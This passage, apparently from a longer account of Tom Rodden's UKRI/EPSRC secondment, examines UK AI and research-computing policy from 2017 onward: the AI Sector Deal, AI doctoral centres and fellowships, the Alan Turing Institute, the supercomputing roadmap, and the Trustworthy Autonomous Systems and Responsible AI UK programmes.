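The government's biography, *Professor Tom Rodden*, lists these two roles but not their duties. Another biography, on the website of REPHRAIN, a research centre on privacy and online harm, credits him with "driving several large scale initiatives" across UKRI but doesn't name them. People usually write or approve their own biographies, so the phrase is weak evidence of what he did.

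UKRI's infrastructure roadmap was a plan for the country's shared research facilities up to about 2030. UKRI divided the work into six sectors and made EPSRC the lead for computing and e-infrastructure. EPSRC also led UKRI's 2019 review of AI. According to EPSRC's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*, people from more than 300 organisations took part, and the results shaped UKRI's plans for AI. In both cases EPSRC gathered the other councils' views and turned them into a common position. It had to persuade the other councils because they kept their own budgets.

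The most likely candidates for the unnamed initiatives are the AI doctoral centres and EPSRC's part of the roadmap, since both crossed council boundaries and began while Rodden was there. The AI review fits less well because he left in January 2019. He could have helped to plan it but had little time to run it. UKRI published the outcome in 2021 as *Transforming our world with AI*.

Rodden's own views on AI policy in this period are hard to establish. On 5 December 2018 he and Peter Bazalgette, the chair of ITV, met the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, to discuss research and skills in the digital and creative industries. The council's *Meeting summary* (2018) lists him as a Nottingham professor and does not record what he said.

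### The Hall-Pesenti review and the AI Sector Deal

AI policy came mainly from elsewhere. In October 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, later Facebook's vice president of AI, published a review for the government called *Growing the AI industry in the UK*. They recommended training more specialists, making data easier to obtain and strengthening the institutions that supported AI. Their remit did not include robotics.

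The government responded in April 2018 with an agreement with industry and universities. According to the government's *AI Sector Deal*, the package was worth up to £0.95bn, of which up to £603m was newly allocated and up to £342m came from existing budgets. The total included contributions from companies and universities, as well as the £93m for robotics in extreme environments that the government had announced a year earlier.

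EPSRC's listed support had three parts: £300m for research in data science and AI, £83m for 159 grants in its AI research area, and £42m for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. EPSRC appears to have already awarded the 159 grants, which averaged about £520,000 each, so the list shows how much AI research EPSRC was supporting but not how much the deal added.

The clearest new commitments were to training and recruitment. Demand for courses was well above supply, and one university told the government that it turned away 13 suitable candidates for every master's place. The number of people starting AI PhDs nearly doubled between 2013 and 2015, but only to just under 400. The government promised to build towards 200 extra doctoral places a year by 2020-21 and to support at least 1,000 PhD places at any one time by 2025. It also promised fellowships to attract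 and keep leading researchers, starting with ten.

Ministers also created an AI Council of people from industry and universities, and an Office for Artificial Intelligence to support it. UKRI set up an advisory board on e-infrastructure that reported to its chief executive. Other people therefore advised on both of Rodden's subjects, AI and e-infrastructure. The government had also settled its main promises on AI around the time UKRI began work.

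### Doctoral centres and fellowships

EPSRC's £492m call for Centres for Doctoral Training was already under way when the government published the Sector Deal. The government added £100m for AI centres, and industry was expected to contribute an estimated £60m. The Sector Deal presented the AI places as part of EPSRC's existing call, but universities dealt with them separately. According to minutes from the University of Cambridge (2018), the university could submit at most 17 outline proposals to the main call, and its AI proposals went to a separate call. Cambridge's AI proposals therefore did not compete with those from chemists or engineers for the 17 places.

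EPSRC announced 75 centres from the main call in February 2019, a few weeks after Rodden left and fewer than it had planned. The AI money paid for another 16 centres, and UKRI funded a second set in 2023. EPSRC gives these figures for the centres and for the Turing AI Fellowships, which it runs for UKRI:

| Scheme | Government money | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| AI doctoral centres, 2018 | £100m | 16 centres |
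| AI doctoral centres, 2023 | £117m | 12 centres, for about 900 students over eight years |
| Turing AI Fellowships, announced 2019 to 2021 | £46m | 30 fellows |
| Further Turing AI Fellowships, started 2023 and 2024 | £20m | 5 fellows |

The newer centres took their first students in the 2024/25 academic year. Even if all 900 of their students enrolled at once, these centres would fall short of the promised 1,000 simultaneous places. To reach that number, the government would also have to count students from the first 16 centres and from other doctoral schemes, such as the centres on related subjects that EPSRC funds separately.

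EPSRC estimated in 2018 that, across all its subjects, 40% of its doctoral graduates went into the private sector and about 35% into higher education. This suited a government that wanted to supply industry, but it meant that more PhD places were only a partial solution for universities trying to replace AI researchers who had left for technology companies. The fellowships were aimed more directly at that problem.

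The first fellowships were awarded in 2019, followed by "acceleration" fellowships in 2020 and five fellowships for world-leading researchers in 2021. The government then paid for five more of these. Two of the additional fellows started in October 2023 and three in October 2024. As of November 2026, EPSRC listed no later round. The extra five fellowships cost £4m each on average, compared with about £1.5m for the first 30. EPSRC wanted fellows to move between universities and companies, which may make an academic career more attractive but also makes it easier to leave.

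Rodden was probably involved in the competition for the first AI doctoral centres, because he was UKRI's lead for AI when EPSRC ran it. The government chose the subject and provided the money. Hall and Pesenti had made the case for more AI training, and the government had already promised the fellowships in the Sector Deal. EPSRC announced the first fellows after Rodden had left.

### The Alan Turing Institute

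Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London founded the Alan Turing Institute with EPSRC in 2015 to work on data science. The institute added AI in November 2017, and in the Sector Deal the government backed its plan to become the national academic institute for both fields. Partners including Lloyd's Register, Intel and ARM provided £30m in addition to EPSRC's £42m.

The institute also grew quickly. According to the University of Bristol, six more universities joined from November 2017, and Bristol and Southampton then brought the total to 13. The wider membership made it easier to call the institute national and gave more universities, each with its own AI research, a stake in its work.

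A review in 2024 criticised the institute's governance. EPSRC continued to support it with a further £100m. EPSRC argues that the institute has "developed to meet the needs" of researchers in data science and AI and helps keep the UK among the best places in the world for this work. That is a reason to have a national institute, but it does not address the criticism of how the institute is run.

EPSRC was the institute's main public sponsor during Rodden's secondment, and his AI role would have brought him into contact with the institute. But it was founded before his secondment began, and its expansion into AI was government policy.

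### Supercomputers and the infrastructure roadmap

EPSRC's *e-Infrastructure Strategy 2018* describes research computing as a pyramid. The universities' own machines, which EPSRC does not fund, are at the bottom. Regional centres, known as Tier 2, are the next level up, and a national supercomputer is above them. EPSRC pays for both of these levels. The largest European machines are at the top, and British researchers could use them through an international partnership that EPSRC led for the UK.

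EPSRC wanted to fund more than computers. Researchers replace a computer every few years but may use the same software for decades, so the strategy included money to maintain software, careers for the engineers who write it, and training for PhD students. EPSRC also wanted a plan for storing research data. It wrote the strategy partly to make sure UKRI's roadmap reflected the needs of engineers and physical scientists. This was slightly awkward, because EPSRC was also coordinating the sector for everyone.

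The *HPC SIG Chairs Report* (2018), from a group representing university supercomputing services, describes an EPSRC panel that shared advice on running these services and contributed to UKRI's strategy. The panel had working groups on industrial users, software, supercomputing and cloud services, skills, and "glue", meaning the networks and access systems that connect everything. The roadmap included only services open to people outside the institution that owned them. This kept the list manageable but excluded the local machines on which many researchers start.

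EPSRC led only part of the roadmap. Mark Thomson, head of the Science and Technology Facilities Council, was responsible for the whole. UKRI stressed in its progress report that the roadmap was not a funding programme and would not be used to judge individual facilities. It could show ministers what researchers needed, but the money had to come from elsewhere.

By then researchers wanted much faster machines. *Massively Parallel Computing*, a set of slides by Yates, Wilkinson and colleagues for a meeting on computing, gave the roadmap's aim as steady investment leading by 2030 to an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. They wanted it for more detailed simulations, running many versions of a model to measure uncertainty, and AI. EPSRC had already paid for JADE, a machine with 176 graphics processors for deep learning. Oxford owned it, and the Hartree Centre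 in Daresbury listed it among its computers.

Yates and colleagues also thought that buyers of supercomputers usually paid too much attention to processor speed and to the Top500, a world ranking of supercomputers, which they said bore little relation to how fast real programs ran. A processor has to wait if memory, storage or the network cannot supply data quickly enough. They recommended measuring what important programs need and designing the machine around that. This takes longer than buying the fastest machine, and it works less well for a national service whose users run very different programs.

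The national supercomputer at the time was ARCHER, at the University of Edinburgh, and ARCHER2 replaced it there in 2021. Because EPSRC was responsible for the national service, Rodden probably knew about the plans for the replacement and had some say in them, though EPSRC's 2018 strategy mentions neither him nor ARCHER2. After he left, EPSRC continued to collect arguments for larger machines, and in October 2020 it received the final version of UKRI's supercomputing science case (2020).

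In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the government planned a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, costing up to £750m, and a twentyfold increase by 2030 in the computing power available to researchers for AI. The 2018 strategy had barely mentioned AI and had treated computing as a service for science and engineering, but by 2025 AI was one of the main reasons for buying supercomputers.

### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

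Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) began as a suggestion from researchers. Under EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative, people inside or outside universities can propose a subject that needs more research. EPSRC develops the most promising proposals and may use them to bid for extra government money. If a bid succeeds, researchers still have to compete for grants, and the people who proposed the idea may not get one. Most ideas are never funded this way.

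The TAS proposal won about £33m from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which UKRI used for research that crossed council boundaries. Many entries in EPSRC's list of ideas give a person to contact, but the TAS entry gives only the hub that the programme later created, so it is unclear who proposed TAS. EPSRC was already collecting big ideas in 2018, so the proposal may have arrived while Rodden was there. In its accounts of the proposal's origin, EPSRC credits the research community and does not mention him.

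EPSRC ran the programme with the research councils for the arts and humanities, the social sciences, and science facilities, and with Innovate UK. The hub was based at Southampton, with King's College London and Nottingham as partners. According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020), the hub received £12m. It was meant to connect researchers and work with regulators, companies and the public, and it set aside £4m for small starter projects. The award came well over a year after Rodden left EPSRC, and Nottingham's part in the hub is not evidence that he influenced it.

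EPSRC also planned seven research nodes, each studying one aspect of the problem. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019) lists the call as offering up to £20.5m, or about £3m per node over 42 months. EPSRC funded six nodes, on functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, security, trust and verifiability. In February 2021 it offered up to £3m for as many as four projects on responsibility, such as who should answer for what an autonomous system does (EPSRC, 2021). That is about the budget for one node, so EPSRC may have used the money planned for the seventh.

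The programme defined trustworthiness broadly. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) requires a trustworthy system to work as people expect for its purpose, and requires its designers to test that it is reliable and fits its legal, ethical and social setting. Whether a system is trustworthy is different from whether people trust it. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system that fails in heavy rain, and a hospital may refuse to use a sound diagnostic tool. The original proposal blurred this difference with the claim that people would "never trust" autonomous systems without basic research on designing and checking them. A better reason for the research is that people often trust technology nobody has checked properly.

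One joint project between the nodes dealt with specification, which means stating exactly what a system must do. At a workshop during a programme-wide meeting, researchers compared the difficulties in their own fields. They found that writing requirements for autonomous systems still depended more on the skill of individual engineers than on an established method. This was especially true of machine learning, where developers often set a target for accuracy or efficiency instead of asking what users need. A target of 99% accuracy for a car's camera, for instance, does not distinguish between missing a litter bin and missing a child. The finding applies to much of the programme, because engineers cannot verify a requirement that nobody has written down. The researchers concluded that the problem needed further work.

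The verifiability node continued some of the work that the nuclear robotics hubs had started. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, by Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, describes the node's research. Two of those colleagues, Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, worked at Manchester, the university that led RAIN.

The effect of the £33m is harder to judge. The TAS team's February 2024 brochure describes the programme's effects in energy, health, defence and other fields, but a team has good reason to choose its best examples. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) is independent of the programme but covers the whole fund. For the last stage, the evaluators consulted more than 280 people, including programme leaders, partners, participants and officials, according to UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026). These people knew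 the programmes well, but many had also run them or received money from them.

### Responsible AI UK

Responsible AI UK followed in 2023, with £30.7m for a consortium that Southampton again led. Its chief executive, Gopal Ramchurn, had also led the TAS hub. The new programme covered AI of any kind, whereas TAS had concentrated on systems that act with little human control. EPSRC says the programme aims to create a network of people and organisations, in the UK and abroad, working on AI that meets the needs of society. The team has produced a toolkit of cards, videos and case studies to help researchers think about the consequences of their work before they finish it.

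By 2025 the programme was putting more effort into practical uses. RAi UK's annual report (2025) lists fellowships for people developing products, including a tool to predict dementia early, software that explains the causes behind an AI system's output, and a system to help banana processors make decisions. Ramchurn described the year as an effort to turn research into "tangible, real-world impact". Some of the fellows' projects would fit equally well in an ordinary programme for new companies. Whether they belong in a responsible AI programme depends on how much the fellows change their products because of what they learn there, which a list of projects cannot show.

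EPSRC has spent more on developing AI than on making it responsible. In February 2024 it announced £80m for nine AI research hubs, three on the mathematics and computing behind AI and six on its use in science, engineering and other fields. It has also put £13m into seven projects on reaching net zero and another £13m into 22 on health. The comparison is rough because UKRI expects all its AI programmes to consider responsibility, and researchers in the hubs may do some work on responsible AI.

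Responsible AI UK has a clear connection to TAS through Southampton and Ramchurn, but a much weaker one to Rodden. He had argued for years that computing researchers should study the people who use their systems. Both programmes took that approach, but many other researchers did too. EPSRC does not name him in its account of either programme, and UKRI chose the Southampton consortium more than four years after he left.
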